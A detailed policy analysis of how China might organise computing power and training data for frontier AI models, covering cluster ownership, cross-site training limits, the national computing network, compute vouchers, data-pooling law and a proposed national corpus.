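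The shared base model is the option most sensitive to events outside the funder's control. Its low score comes almost entirely from the assumption that private laboratories will supply 90 percent of what it offers. If they supplied less than about 70 percent, it would score higher than basic research, and if they supplied only 40 percent, its benefit would reach 3.8 yuan, nearly twice that of basic research. The reserve is meant for such a shortfall in private supply. The funder can watch for one by checking, with each major Chinese release, whether the developer still publishes the parameters and on what terms, and can prepare by keeping together a training team that could use the money quickly.

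## Deciding who should hold the computing power

The way chip ownership is divided limits how large a model anyone can train. One organisation can own a single very large cluster. Many organisations can own smaller clusters and accept outside work through a scheduling network, which is the system the Chinese government is building. Or companies can buy their own chips and compete, which is how most of China's best-known models were developed.

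### Three ways to own 100,000 chips

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips as fast as the H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3. One owner with all of them in one place could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times the size of V4-Pro's, in 34 days. An owner with a tenth of the chips would need 340 days, and competitors would probably have released better models by then. Dividing the chips wouldn't delay a group of smaller runs, though. Ten owners could each pretrain a V4-Pro at the same time in 33 days, and a single owner could do the ten runs one after another in the same total time.

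A single cluster is technically the safer purchase because its owner can divide it among ten teams when that makes sense, while ten separate clusters are hard to combine. But the owner has to choose the teams, and if it backs a poor design, most of the country's capacity goes into that design. An owner that also trains models has a reason to keep rivals out. Ten competing owners will waste chips by repeating each other's work, but they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

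A scheduling network mainly keeps chips busy. Suppose ten teams each need a 10,000-chip cluster half the time, at unrelated times. If each buys its own, half the chips are idle on average. If they share, seven clusters can meet all requests almost 95 percent of the time, which saves 30,000 chips. The real saving would be smaller, because laboratories compete and tend to want chips in the same months.

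This benefit only requires the network to move whole jobs between sites, which is easy. V3's training text is roughly 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could deliver it in 20 minutes, and the job would then run for weeks without using the link again.

| | One owner, one cluster | Many owners, linked | Many owners, competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | The whole cluster | Usually one site | One owner's cluster |
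| Idle chips | Few, if outsiders can book time | Few, if jobs can move | More |
| Who chooses the projects | The owner | Users, from what is on offer | Each company |
| Main risk | One bad choice wastes most of the capacity | Plenty of capacity for small jobs, none for large ones | Repeated work and no very large run |

### Why linked sites are not one cluster

Training one model on two sites at once is much harder than moving a job between them. Each site would hold a full copy of the model and train it on its own share of the text. At the end of every step, the sites would have to average their corrections to the parameters. The next step starts from the averaged version, so the chips would sit idle until the corrections arrived.

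Each training step of Huawei's 718-billion-parameter model took 17.2 seconds on about 6,000 Ascend chips. If two centres, each with 6,000 such chips, trained the model together and sent two bytes per parameter, each would have to send the other 1.4 terabytes after every step.

In its five-year plan for information and communications, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants links between computing centres to carry at least 400 gigabits a second. In an earlier call for research, the ministry (2025) asked for equipment that sends 1.6 terabits a second on a single wavelength, meaning one colour of light in an optical fibre. The table shows how long the exchange would take at these speeds and how much of the time the chips would wait, assuming that links run at full speed and that calculation stops during the transfer. With ten sites, the usual method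 of averaging requires each site to send 1.8 times as much data as with two.

| Link from each site | Exchange, two sites | Time spent waiting | Exchange, ten sites | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 29 seconds | 63% | 52 seconds | 75% |
| 1.6 terabits a second | 7 seconds | 29% | 13 seconds | 43% |
| 6.4 terabits a second (four wavelengths) | 2 seconds | 9% | 3 seconds | 16% |

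Real systems do better than this, because they can start sending the corrections for some layers of the model while the chips are still working on others. This overlap could absorb most of a 7-second exchange, but a 29-second exchange would still delay training because it lasts longer than the step. Some developers also send four bytes per parameter, which doubles every figure. More spending can solve much of the problem, since a fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths, and two large centres with dedicated fibre between them could train together reasonably well. Training across ten centres with ten owners is harder, because the slowest link limits the speed of all of them.

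Distance also causes delay, which extra wavelengths do not reduce. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the delay between Inner Mongolia and Beijing at no more than 5 milliseconds. That is trivial for one exchange every 17 seconds. But a model of this size does not fit on one chip, so within each site developers spread it across many chips, which swap intermediate results at every layer. If each swap took 5 milliseconds to travel between sites, a model with 60 layers and four swaps per layer would spend 1.2 seconds waiting for each small batch of text, and a training step may involve dozens of these batches. Better equipment hardly helps, because light itself takes time to travel. The ministry wants transmission devices to add no more than 30 microseconds, which is how long light takes to cover six kilometres of fibre. Developers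 therefore have to keep the layer-by-layer swaps inside one site and send only the averaged corrections over long distances.

The third obstacle, and probably the most awkward one in China, is mixing different kinds of chips. As calculated earlier, an H800 processes training text more than six times as fast as an Ascend chip. If a cluster had equal numbers of each and gave every chip the same amount of work, the H800s would be idle most of the time, and the cluster would run at less than a third of the speed of the H800s alone. Dividing the work in proportion to each chip's speed avoids this, but adding an equal number of Ascend chips to the H800s would still increase the speed by only 16 percent, before counting the work of writing and testing software for both kinds.

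Developers have nevertheless trained models across several sites. Google did so with its first Gemini models in 2023, averaging corrections at every step. It had the advantage of owning all the data centres, the network between them and the chips, which shared one design. Other researchers have tried exchanging corrections less often. If Huawei's two hypothetical centres averaged their models once every 100 steps, the 29-second transfer would happen once every 29 minutes and take up less than 2 percent of the time. However, the copies could drift apart between transfers, making the averaged model worse.

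Google DeepMind's *DiLoCo* (2023) tested this with eight groups of chips. Its model was as good as one trained normally and needed 500 times less communication, but the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters. In late 2024 the US start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. This took about one fifty-fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3, by the formula for training compute. These results make joint training between Chinese sites plausible, but neither project tested it at anywhere near a trillion parameters.

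Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips much better. Separate sites can generate attempts at problems independently and send them back as text, which takes up little data. They need a fresh copy of the model only occasionally, and slower domestic chips can take part without holding up faster ones. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, a network of ordinary centres becomes more useful to a frontier laboratory, though the laboratory still needs one large cluster for pretraining.

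### What the state has built and what it is considering

East Data West Computing (东数西算), the oldest of the state's current projects, began in 2022. It aims to move data processing from the crowded eastern cities to western regions with cheap land and renewable power. In 2023 five government bodies, including the NDRC and the industry ministry, issued a policy to develop the project into a national computing network. The wider network now has eight national hubs, ten data-centre clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply.

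Inner Mongolia is the usual success story. Xinhua reports that green electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that the climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months a year, and that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have set up there. These are large advantages for ordinary data storage and processing, but they matter less for AI chips because the hardware costs far more than the power. If an eastern city charges twice as much for power and a chip with its cooling draws one kilowatt, moving the chip west saves 0.35 yuan an hour. At the higher server price used earlier, the hardware costs 36 yuan per chip-hour, so the saving is about 1 percent of the hardware cost, and four extra idle days a year would cancel it. The stronger reason to build in the west is that an eastern city may have no spare power.

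Many centres in the network are not especially far west. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) describes 36 data centres in Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, that serve companies such as Huawei and JD.com. Another centre, in the mountains of Hubei, has cheap hydropower and handles tourism, government services and satellite data. A company built a satellite receiving station next to it, so even in a national network some customers still spend money to be near a data centre.

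In 2022 Peng Cheng Laboratory began using software to link AI computing centres in different cities into China Computing Net (中国算力网), so that a researcher could submit a job once and have it run wherever there was room. Local governments, companies and other organisations built their own networks, including one for supercomputers. To connect these networks, the industry ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan on linking computing centres, calls for China Computing Net and the others to adopt common standards. The ministry wants common labels, interfaces and trading rules in place by 2026, and most of the country's public computing power connected by 2028.

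The action plan describes the effort as market-led with government encouragement. It applies to "public" computing power, which in context seems to mean capacity that owners offer to outside users. If so, the plan does not cover the chips that platform companies keep for their own models, which are the ones a frontier project would most want.

The national scheduling platform, the part that users can see, had subplatforms in ten provinces and cities, more than 100 suppliers and over 1,000 registered business users in August 2025, according to *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025). By September 2026, Xinhua was reporting over 200 suppliers and more than 10,000 business users, and the ministry was connecting platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions. That is quick growth, but registrations are weak evidence of use. The number of chip-hours customers booked would be much better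 evidence.

Ma's main example shows that the platform is useful for small jobs. A Beijing healthcare company paid 10,000 yuan to run an AI job on machines in Ningxia, in the north-west, when buying and maintaining servers would typically have cost over 2 million. Most of that difference comes from renting instead of buying, and the company could have rented in Beijing too. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 yuan buys around 700 chip-hours. V3's final run took almost 4,000 times as many.

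The ministry has also tried to get the missing technology developed. In February 2025 it published 22 research tasks and invited companies and public institutions to take them on, in what it calls a challenge campaign (揭榜). Selected teams have up to two years, after which outside assessors test the results. The ministry normally names no more than three winners per task. This is a sensible way to fund engineering, because several teams can attempt the same problem and the test comes at the end. The notice does not state how much money winners receive.

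The tasks suggest what the ministry thought Chinese computing centres could not yet do reliably. One team has to keep a training platform for trillion-parameter models stable for at least 30 days on 10,000 chips, with at least 95 percent of the time spent on useful training. Another has to pool centres in more than five national hubs, using at least four types of chip, and restart interrupted training within minutes. A third has to develop the fast links used in the calculation above. All of these are targets for 2026. The action plan goes further and aims for clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips of different makes that train a single model with up to ten trillion parameters.

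In April 2026 China's leadership made the computing network one of the "Six Networks", an infrastructure programme that also covers water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. China Money Network, summarising a Straits Times article, puts the cost of all six at over $5 trillion by 2030. Government bonds and policy-bank loans are to fund public works, and private partners are to fund projects that earn revenue. The $5 trillion is not a measure of AI spending, since most of the six networks have little to do with training models.

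Two months later, reports described a far more centralised approach. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) says the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network, the sites would form a single grid by 2028, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including chips. Sovereign debt would provide most of the funding, supplemented by bank loans and private capital, according to *China planeia avançar com 295 mil milhões para construção de centros de dados* (Pires, 2026). Both articles rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so they count as one report. *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) also calls the plan "proposed".

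If the plan goes ahead as described, it would spend an average of 400 billion yuan a year. That is a little over two-fifths of what Rhodium Group expects companies and operators to invest in 2026, though the two sums may overlap. Spending half of the plan's 2 trillion yuan on eight-chip servers at 10 million yuan each would buy 800,000 chips. These could be divided among eight sites with 100,000 chips each or eighty sites with 10,000 each, and that division matters more for training a frontier model than the total number of chips.

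Putting the telecom operators in charge makes some practical sense. They own the fibre, and China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That equals a quarter of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, although the contracted centres may take years to open. But China Mobile also wants to develop its own technology "from chips to models" and is an investor in DeepSeek, so a laboratory competing with DeepSeek might reasonably question whether China Mobile would allocate computing power fairly.

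The ministry's own five-year plan, which is official and more modest, followed in September. The ministry wants national AI computing capacity to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second). The plan calls for "orderly" construction of clusters with 10,000 chips, 100,000 chips or more, and for greater efforts to make systems work with domestic chips. It sets no quota for domestic suppliers and does not put the operators in charge.

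The target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 is about four and a half times the capacity at the end of June 2026, which was 2,185 EFLOPS, and six times the 1,590 recorded for 2025. It is not ambitious, because reaching it takes growth of only about 40 percent a year, and capacity grew 177 percent in the year to June. At that rate, China would pass 9,800 before the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives an NDRC figure of 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July. That would be a 12 percent rise in a month, though the two agencies may count differently.

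Several news reports gave the same plan's investment figure as 3.8 trillion yuan of information infrastructure by 2030. That is less than 3 percent more than the 3.7 trillion yuan in the ministry's table for the previous five years. The total includes mobile networks and broadband, and it covers large internet companies as well as the telecom operators. It is hard to reconcile with Rhodium Group's forecasts, which add up to about 2.2 trillion yuan for 2026 and 2027 alone. Either the ministry counts much less of the companies' AI spending than Rhodium does, or it expects the boom to fade.

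| Project | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| East Data West Computing | 2022 | Adopted and operating |
| China Computing Net | 2022 | Operating; due to adopt common standards |
| Challenge tenders | February 2025 | Adopted; technical targets set for 2026 |
| Action plan on linking centres | May 2025 | Adopted; public computing power to be linked by 2028 |
| National scheduling platform | 2025 | Operating and expanding |
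| Six Networks | April 2026 | Adopted |
| 2-trillion-yuan data-centre network | June 2026 | Reported draft, from anonymous sources |
| 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 | September 2026 | Adopted target |

### Compute vouchers

Compute vouchers let more companies afford to rent computing power without changing who owns it. With a 40 percent voucher, a company with 6 million yuan can rent 10 million yuan worth of computing power. It can choose its supplier and chips where the city allows it, and it can stop renting if the project fails. A city that builds its own centre, by contrast, is committed to its choice of chips for years.

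Shenzhen budgets up to 500 million yuan a year for computing vouchers. At a 50 percent subsidy, that supports 1 billion yuan of rentals, or about 71 million chip-hours at $2 each. One laboratory could use that to pretrain nine models the size of V4-Pro. Split evenly among 500 companies, it gives each about 143,000 chip-hours, about what DeepSeek reported using to turn V3 into R1. That is enough for a good team to do important work with an existing base model, but far too little to train a new one at the frontier.

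Other cities combine vouchers with support for building centres. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, subsidises both computing power and electricity. It also has a 2-billion-yuan guidance fund that gives priority to power and computing infrastructure, and more than half of the fund has already been paid out. Such a city supports both the suppliers and the buyers of computing power. If its centre is empty, it can pay customers to use it, and the subsidised use will look like unsubsidised demand in the usage figures.

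The design has other weaknesses because the city pays based on invoices. In the simplest fraud, two companies with the same owner could sign a rental contract for 10 million yuan, do no computing, and collect 5 million yuan from the city. A company might also rent computing time at half price and resell it at 70 percent of the normal rate. An owner could get around a per-company limit by splitting one business into several. None of these abuses would be easy to spot from invoices alone.

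Suppliers can also capture a subsidy legally by raising prices. Suppose a chip-hour costs 10 yuan and the city introduces a 50 percent voucher. If the supplier then charges 16 yuan, the customer pays 8 and saves 2, while the supplier collects 6 more than before, so three-quarters of the city's 8 yuan goes to the supplier. Such price increases are most likely when chips are scarce, because vouchers raise demand without increasing supply.

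A city can prevent most of this fairly cheaply. It can pay only for chip-hours recorded in the supplier's job logs, compare prices with those paid by unsubsidised customers, and exclude contracts between related companies. It can also let recipients spend their vouchers at centres in other provinces, which tests whether its own centre can compete, though local officials may resist sending the city's money elsewhere. The national platform already monitors computing centres across the country and could supply much of the data.

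### The dispute over scattered chips

The case for concentration starts from how much China's chips could do together. If all the capacity that the ministry counted in June 2026 worked on one training run at 30 percent of its peak speed, it could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about 18 days. In practice, the chips are spread across the country. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that 52 facilities had more than 10,000 accelerators each. A site with 10,000 Ascend chips of the kind Huawei tested in 2025 could pretrain roughly one V4-Pro in six months.

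Several delegates to the 2024 Two Sessions anticipated this kind of problem, although they disagreed about the remedy. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, asked for a "unified national market" in computing services, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024). Ma Kui, who runs China Mobile's Sichuan branch, pointed out that AI researchers were mostly in Beijing and Shanghai while much of the computing power was in smaller cities. He and an executive of the equipment maker ZTE called for more investment and coordination, which would bring their companies business.

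Zhang Yunquan, whose plan for a sovereign base model depends on concentrated computing power, thought linking the centres would not meet that need. He said East Data West Computing mainly served traditional data centres and cloud customers and would not help anyone train a large model. The technical limits largely support his view, and so do the government's examples. Officials regularly list large-model training among the network's uses, but the examples still feature tourism, satellite images and a small healthcare job.

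Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, raised the main objection to Zhang's side in 2024, when he said that pooling existing chips by state order was no longer realistic. There are good reasons to agree. Companies bought those chips with their own money and are using them to serve customers. The chips are of different makes, in buildings hundreds of kilometres apart, and the engineers who know how to run them work for the owners. Seizing them would also discourage companies from buying more.

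A government order to pool chips would achieve little. If Beijing had moved ByteDance's and Tencent's H200s into one building in August 2026, the cluster of about 20,000 chips would have needed more than four and a half years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP at the speed per chip achieved in training DeepSeek-V3. China's two best-known buyers would have lost their newest hardware to a cluster still far too small for a training run of that size.

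Xue's objection applies to chips that already have owners. It has little bearing on chips that nobody has bought yet, which the state can do much to influence through loans, land, power and its own telecom companies. In response to the dispute, the government is linking the existing centres for general use, and its five-year plan also adds very large clusters, which are a partial concession to Zhang. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, told China Daily that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether businesses can find and use them. ServerNews says that some of the western centres are idle.

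Investors have concentrated some of the money for computing power in individual companies. DeepSeek's second funding round was large enough to buy about 44,000 Nvidia B300s at the Chinese price at the time, if the company could get them and spent everything on them. State investors joined the round by buying shares in a laboratory with a record of good models, and nobody had to give up any chips. The larger platform companies can afford clusters of similar size. Scattered ownership has probably delayed the largest possible Chinese training run, but a shortage of good chips, which joining sites together would not relieve, has delayed it more.

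A public funder's choice is therefore mostly about new capacity. If it wants to support pretraining, it should pay for a few large sites, each with one type of chip, and let several teams book time on them under published rules. An operator can own such a site as long as someone with no stake in any laboratory runs the queue. Smaller centres are fine for inference, small research jobs and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, and the scheduling network is a good way to fill them. Before paying for a site whose operator promises frontier training, the funder can apply the ministry's own standard by asking the operator to keep one job running on 10,000 chips for 30 days.

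## Deciding who should hold the training data

Many developers can use the same data at once, which is not true of chips. If ten laboratories each need 10,000 chips for the same month, someone has to supply 100,000 chips. If all ten want the 60 terabytes of text that DeepSeek-V3 needed, the owner can copy it ten times for little more than the price of the disks. Sharing data is also harder to undo than renting out chips, because the owner can't take back a file that others have copied or what a model has learned from it.

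On cost alone, everyone should train on everything. Law, rivalry and privacy prevent this, and each affects some holders more than others.

### Who holds what

| Holder | Data | Main obstacle to pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Platform companies | Chats, videos, searches, purchases | Rivalry and privacy |
| Publishers and media | Books, journals, news | Copyright |
| State bodies | Maps, court records, weather, statistics | Secrecy and separate departments |
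| Hospitals | Scans, notes, test results | Privacy |
| Open web | Pages that anyone can read | Copyright, uneven quality |

Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* that the biggest technology companies hold most high-quality training data, which makes it hard for newcomers to obtain. They also report that little medical and transport data is open, and that AI companies pay high fees for the data they need.

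Public bodies have started listing the data they hold. By August 2026, the national registration platform for public data had more than 300,000 entries, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家公共数据资源登记平台已登记量超30万项* (2026). Developers can use these entries to learn what data exists, but they still have to obtain it.

*Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) explains that Chinese technical standards sort training data by sensitivity. They rate encyclopaedias, web pages, academic papers and industry reports as low, and records from an organisation's internal systems as high. Developers are least likely to already have these internal records.

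### The rules on pooling

In December 2022, the Party leadership and the State Council issued a policy known as the Twenty Data Measures (数据二十条). It separates the rights to hold data, process it and sell products made from it, without settling who owns it. A hospital could keep its scans while letting a company train a diagnostic model on them and sell the model.

The policy is not a statute, and it leaves many disputes open. *AI领域数据合理使用的司法实践与产业启示*, published in March 2026 by CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, found that there was still no common standard for dividing rights among data collectors, data organisers and the original owners. Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and trading in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024, according to *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026).

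Since September 2026, a data holder can register its rights at a data exchange in Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen and receive a certificate that is valid nationwide. Science and Technology Daily's *数据也可申请全国通用“身份证”了* (2026) explains that registration is voluntary. The exchange checks where the data came from, publishes the application so that others can object, and refuses data from illegal sources. A certificate can support a loan application or serve as evidence in a dispute. It should help most with records a company produced itself, and less with a collection of web pages, because thousands of authors may have claims on the collection.

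The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, generally requires a company to tell people and get their separate consent before passing their personal information to another company. Medical records count as sensitive and have stricter rules. The law exempts anonymised data only if nobody can work out whom it describes. Doctors' notes are difficult to anonymise because they may mention a village, a job and an unusual diagnosis. Records of rare diseases, where pooling would help most, are therefore among the hardest to anonymise.

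Copyright law is less settled. Workers' Daily's *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？* (2026) describes three rulings:

- A Hangzhou court said that training can be fair use if its purpose is not to reproduce a work's expression and it does not harm the work's normal use.
- The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court found that copying infringes only when the model's output reproduces the original.
- The Guangzhou Internet Court held an image site liable for generating pictures of the character Ultraman. It refused to order the company to delete him from its training data, because the plaintiff had no direct proof that he was in it.

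叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, take the stricter view that storing works on a server for training may well infringe copyright.

These rulings help private laboratories more than they would help a public pool. A laboratory that trains on a book keeps the copy to itself and leaves little evidence that it used the book, but a platform that supplies the book to 50 developers is distributing copies, which the Hangzhou court's reasoning does not obviously cover. A state pool might therefore have to pay for text that private developers use for free.

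In May 2026, 22 publishing and media organisations called on developers to get permission before using their works. Zhang Hongbo, who runs the China Written Works Copyright Society, told Workers' Daily that organisations like his could grant blanket licences. A pool could then sign one contract instead of thousands. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar, would rather exempt training from copyright, because checking every work would be too expensive for small companies.

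The government mainly plans to leave the data where it is. The *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), issued by the NDRC, National Data Administration and MIIT, call for a single national catalogue with common identifiers and interfaces. Sensitive data is to be "available and invisible", meaning that users can run calculations on it without seeing it. Trials run until 2026, construction follows in 2027 and 2028, and the main structure is due by 2029.

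Leaving data with its holders suits small models better than large ones. In federated learning, one of the methods the guidelines list, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes. Hospitals can train a diagnostic model this way, but to pretrain a model the size of Huawei's 718-billion-parameter one, each would need thousands of chips and would have to send 1.4 terabytes after every training step. Developers also read samples of their training text to find errors, which they cannot do if the text is hidden from them.

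### The proposal for a national corpus

In 2025 Li Xingteng, Feng Feng and Huang Liqiang proposed a national corpus, a large, organised collection of text or other training material. In *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”*, published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, they argued that a shared platform would save companies from collecting the same data repeatedly.

A central platform would keep the catalogue and set standards. Regional platforms would store and process most of the data, and the central platform would fetch a dataset from them when a developer asked for it. The central platform would collect data directly only from ministries, central state-owned companies and the national e-government system.

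The platform would turn public, company and specialist data into pretraining text, examples of good answers, and test sets. Li and colleagues also want more material on traditional culture and Chinese values, because they expect models trained on English text to favour Western values.

They list four possible operators and mostly describe their strengths. The drawbacks below follow from each operator's other roles.

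| Operator | Strength | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Administration | Can set one national plan | Would regulate a market in which it also sells |
| State Information Center or CAICT, on commission | Experience with national IT projects | Little power over companies that refuse to share |
| Joint body of regional computing hubs or AI training bases | Close to local data and chips | Many local governments have to agree |
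| State telecom operators | Networks and data centres | Two of them own shares in DeepSeek |

The proposal is weakest on how to pay contributors. The platform is to serve the public and cover its costs by selling data products, but Li and colleagues say only that it should set prices and divide revenue "scientifically". A book of 200,000 Chinese characters is about 133,000 tokens, at 1.5 characters per token. If the platform earned 100 million yuan a year from a trillion tokens and paid contributors by volume, the book's publisher would receive about 13 yuan, which few publishers would accept.

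Paying contributors by how useful their data is would be fairer but expensive. The platform would have to train a model with and without each contributor's data and compare the results. If each comparison took 1 percent of V3's pretraining compute, testing 1,000 contributors would cost about $53 million, or 370 million yuan, which is more than the platform earned.

Developers could also pay per use. Apple plans to pay news publishers when Siri uses their articles, according to STAR Market Daily's *大模型“吃”了全网的语料* (2026). This works when software looks up a particular article, but nobody can reliably count how often a pretrained model draws on one book. A fixed licence fee, negotiated with a whole industry at once, looks the most practical.

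Companies have other reasons to refuse. Li and colleagues observe that many firms are unsure where their data came from or who owns it, and would take a legal risk by publishing it. They therefore collect their own data and keep it. Rivalry also discourages sharing. If ten laboratories each contribute a dataset, each gains nine, but a laboratory that keeps its own dataset secret still gains the other nine. The platform could restrict access to contributors, but that would exclude start-ups with no data, which need the pool most.

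Some companies may also worry about state oversight. Hoffman notes that data exchanges log transactions, and that the Data Security Law requires them to give data to security agencies on demand. Companies that hold data already have similar duties, but a central record would help officials find out what each one has.

### What the state has built since

The National Dataset Management Service Platform, which began a trial on 29 April 2026, comes closest to the proposal. Hoffman reports that the National Data Development Research Institute runs it under the National Data Administration. It offers a catalogue, search and quality evaluation, and the datasets stay with their holders. An official plan from June 2026 calls for datasets in 19 sectors, from farming to public security.

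The national totals are much larger than anything on that platform. The total for June 2025 comes from Hoffman; the total for December is from 高 (2025), *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*; the total for June 2026 is from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026); and the total for August is from GDN Online (2026). A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.

| Date | "High-quality" datasets | Total volume (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes) |
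|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 | 11 |
| December 2025 | 100,000 | 890 | 9 |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 | 13 |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 | 14 |

These figures count datasets nationwide, regardless of who holds them. The national platform had published just over 1,700 of them by August, or 1.3 percent, according to 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026). The platform number needs confirming because the article is labeled as AI-generated from third-party data.

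Officially, a "high-quality" dataset must be ready for training and able to improve a model's performance. The standards also include a "correct" viewpoint. The totals do not show how many datasets have improved a model.

A platform in Shanghai gives a better idea of how sharing works in practice. By September 2026 it had gathered 6,255 datasets from 1,550 research projects, in 702 file formats, according to Xinhua's *上海科学数据管理与共享服务平台上线* (2026). They totaled 32 terabytes, or about 5 gigabytes each on average. The national average per dataset is nearly 3,000 times that, which suggests that video and sensor recordings make up most of the national total.

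The state has also invested in labelling, which means marking up data so that a model can learn from it. 吴 and 刘 (2026) report in *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* that seven pilot cities had labelled 119 petabytes by June 2026 and that the industry employed 140,000 people. Many buyers presumably don't yet accept that they should pay for good data. In July a deputy head of the National Data Administration spoke of building a consensus on "paying for high-quality data", according to 东方财富网's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12万个* (2026).

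### How much of a frontier training set a state pool could supply

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens take up about 132 terabytes at four bytes each. The national datasets are almost 14,000 times larger, but that ratio means very little. A few hours of video take up more space than thousands of books, so an estimate has to start from text.

| Possible contribution | Tokens | Share of V4-Pro's training text |
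|---|---|---|
| One million licensed books | 0.13 trillion | 0.4% |
| Shanghai's science platform, if 5% of it is text | 0.4 trillion | 1% |
| A third of the Chinese text in a mixed Chinese and English set | 1.2 trillion | 4% |

The last row uses an estimate, quoted by Li and colleagues, that there is about eight times as much English text as Chinese. In a set containing only those two languages in that ratio, Chinese would make up a ninth, or 3.7 trillion tokens. The one-third and 5 percent shares are guesses.

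Together the three rows come to about 5 percent. The share of new material would be smaller, because the rows overlap and developers already have much of the public text. The Shanghai platform's 32 terabytes are in 702 formats, so they are clearly not all text. If they were all plain text, that platform alone could supply 24 percent.

A state data pool is therefore unlikely to determine whether anyone in China can pretrain a frontier model. It could matter more in post-training, where a few thousand cases checked by doctors or engineers may teach a model something it could not learn from the web.

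### Is Chinese-language data a bottleneck?

Zhou Yuan, founder of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, told the 2024 Two Sessions that good Chinese data was scarce. Yu reports that he wanted the country to build a "reservoir" of it, and complained that the industry was more interested in drawing water than in storing it. He asked for common labelling standards, a better system for trading data and more open public data. Zhihu's answers are the kind of text such a reservoir would need, so his company could benefit.

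Zhou pointed out that Chinese made up less than 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's training data and English over 92.6 percent. Those figures describe what OpenAI collected and don't measure how much Chinese text exists. They may even weaken his argument, because ChatGPT could write fluent Chinese although so little of its training data was in Chinese.

Li Hang of ByteDance disagreed at the Beijing panel that month. He accepted that good Chinese text was scarcer, especially online, but thought machine translation could make data in one language usable in the other, according to Bit Wise. Zhang Hongjiang also thought there were many ways to make up for missing data.

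Translating English texts cannot provide material that nobody has written in English. Zhang Qin, a manager at the state broadcaster CCTV, gave the example of ChatGPT listing two poems with five characters to a line when asked for famous Chinese poems with seven. She wanted CCTV to lead an effort to pool data on traditional culture.

Later events mostly support Li Hang on general ability. DeepSeek trained its first large language model on about 2 trillion tokens and V2 on 8.1 trillion, and V4-Pro's training set is 16 times as large as the first model's. A shortage of Chinese text did not stop that growth, though much of the added data may be code or text in other languages. Zhou's concern is still reasonable for Chinese law, medicine and culture, where English sources are often poor substitutes.

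Synthetic data, which models or other programs generate for training, has further weakened the case for a general data reservoir. A model can produce many mathematics problems and programs, and software can check the answers. Chinese sales of synthetic-data generation rose from 0.95 billion yuan in 2021 to 4.5 billion in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *推动模数共振* (2026).

Li Xingteng and colleagues treat synthetic data as a supplement to real data, because generated text can repeat a model's errors and may not match the real world. These limits are clearest where generated text cannot be checked automatically. For example, a model can write many plausible case histories for a rare disease, but they add no medical knowledge if no doctor has recorded how real patients responded.

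Demand has moved in the same direction. People's Daily's *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration's meeting on datasets in November 2026 concluded that model companies' concern had shifted from whether data exists to whether it is the right data. For robotics and world models, Beijing's third list of wanted datasets for 2026 includes first-person videos of people handling objects, readings from robot grippers and three-dimensional designs. CSET's translation of the draft dataset plan, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), also describes data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for AI that deals with the physical world. A funder with money for a reservoir should probably buy these recordings and expert records before more general text.

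### If one body held both data and computing power

The government already plans data and computing centres together, covering both in the same infrastructure guidelines. Li and colleagues suggest four possible operators for the corpus, two of which would link it to the computing hubs or the telecom companies.

Putting data and chips under one operator has an advantage when the data is sensitive. A hospital could place its records in a secure centre, where a team trains a model and leaves with only the model. The operator could approve the project, provide the chips and check the logs. Training where the data is stored also saves time when the files are very large. Moving 100 petabytes of video over a 400-gigabit-per-second link would take 23 days. The same link can move training text in under an hour, so there is no technical reason for the owner of the chips to own the text as well.

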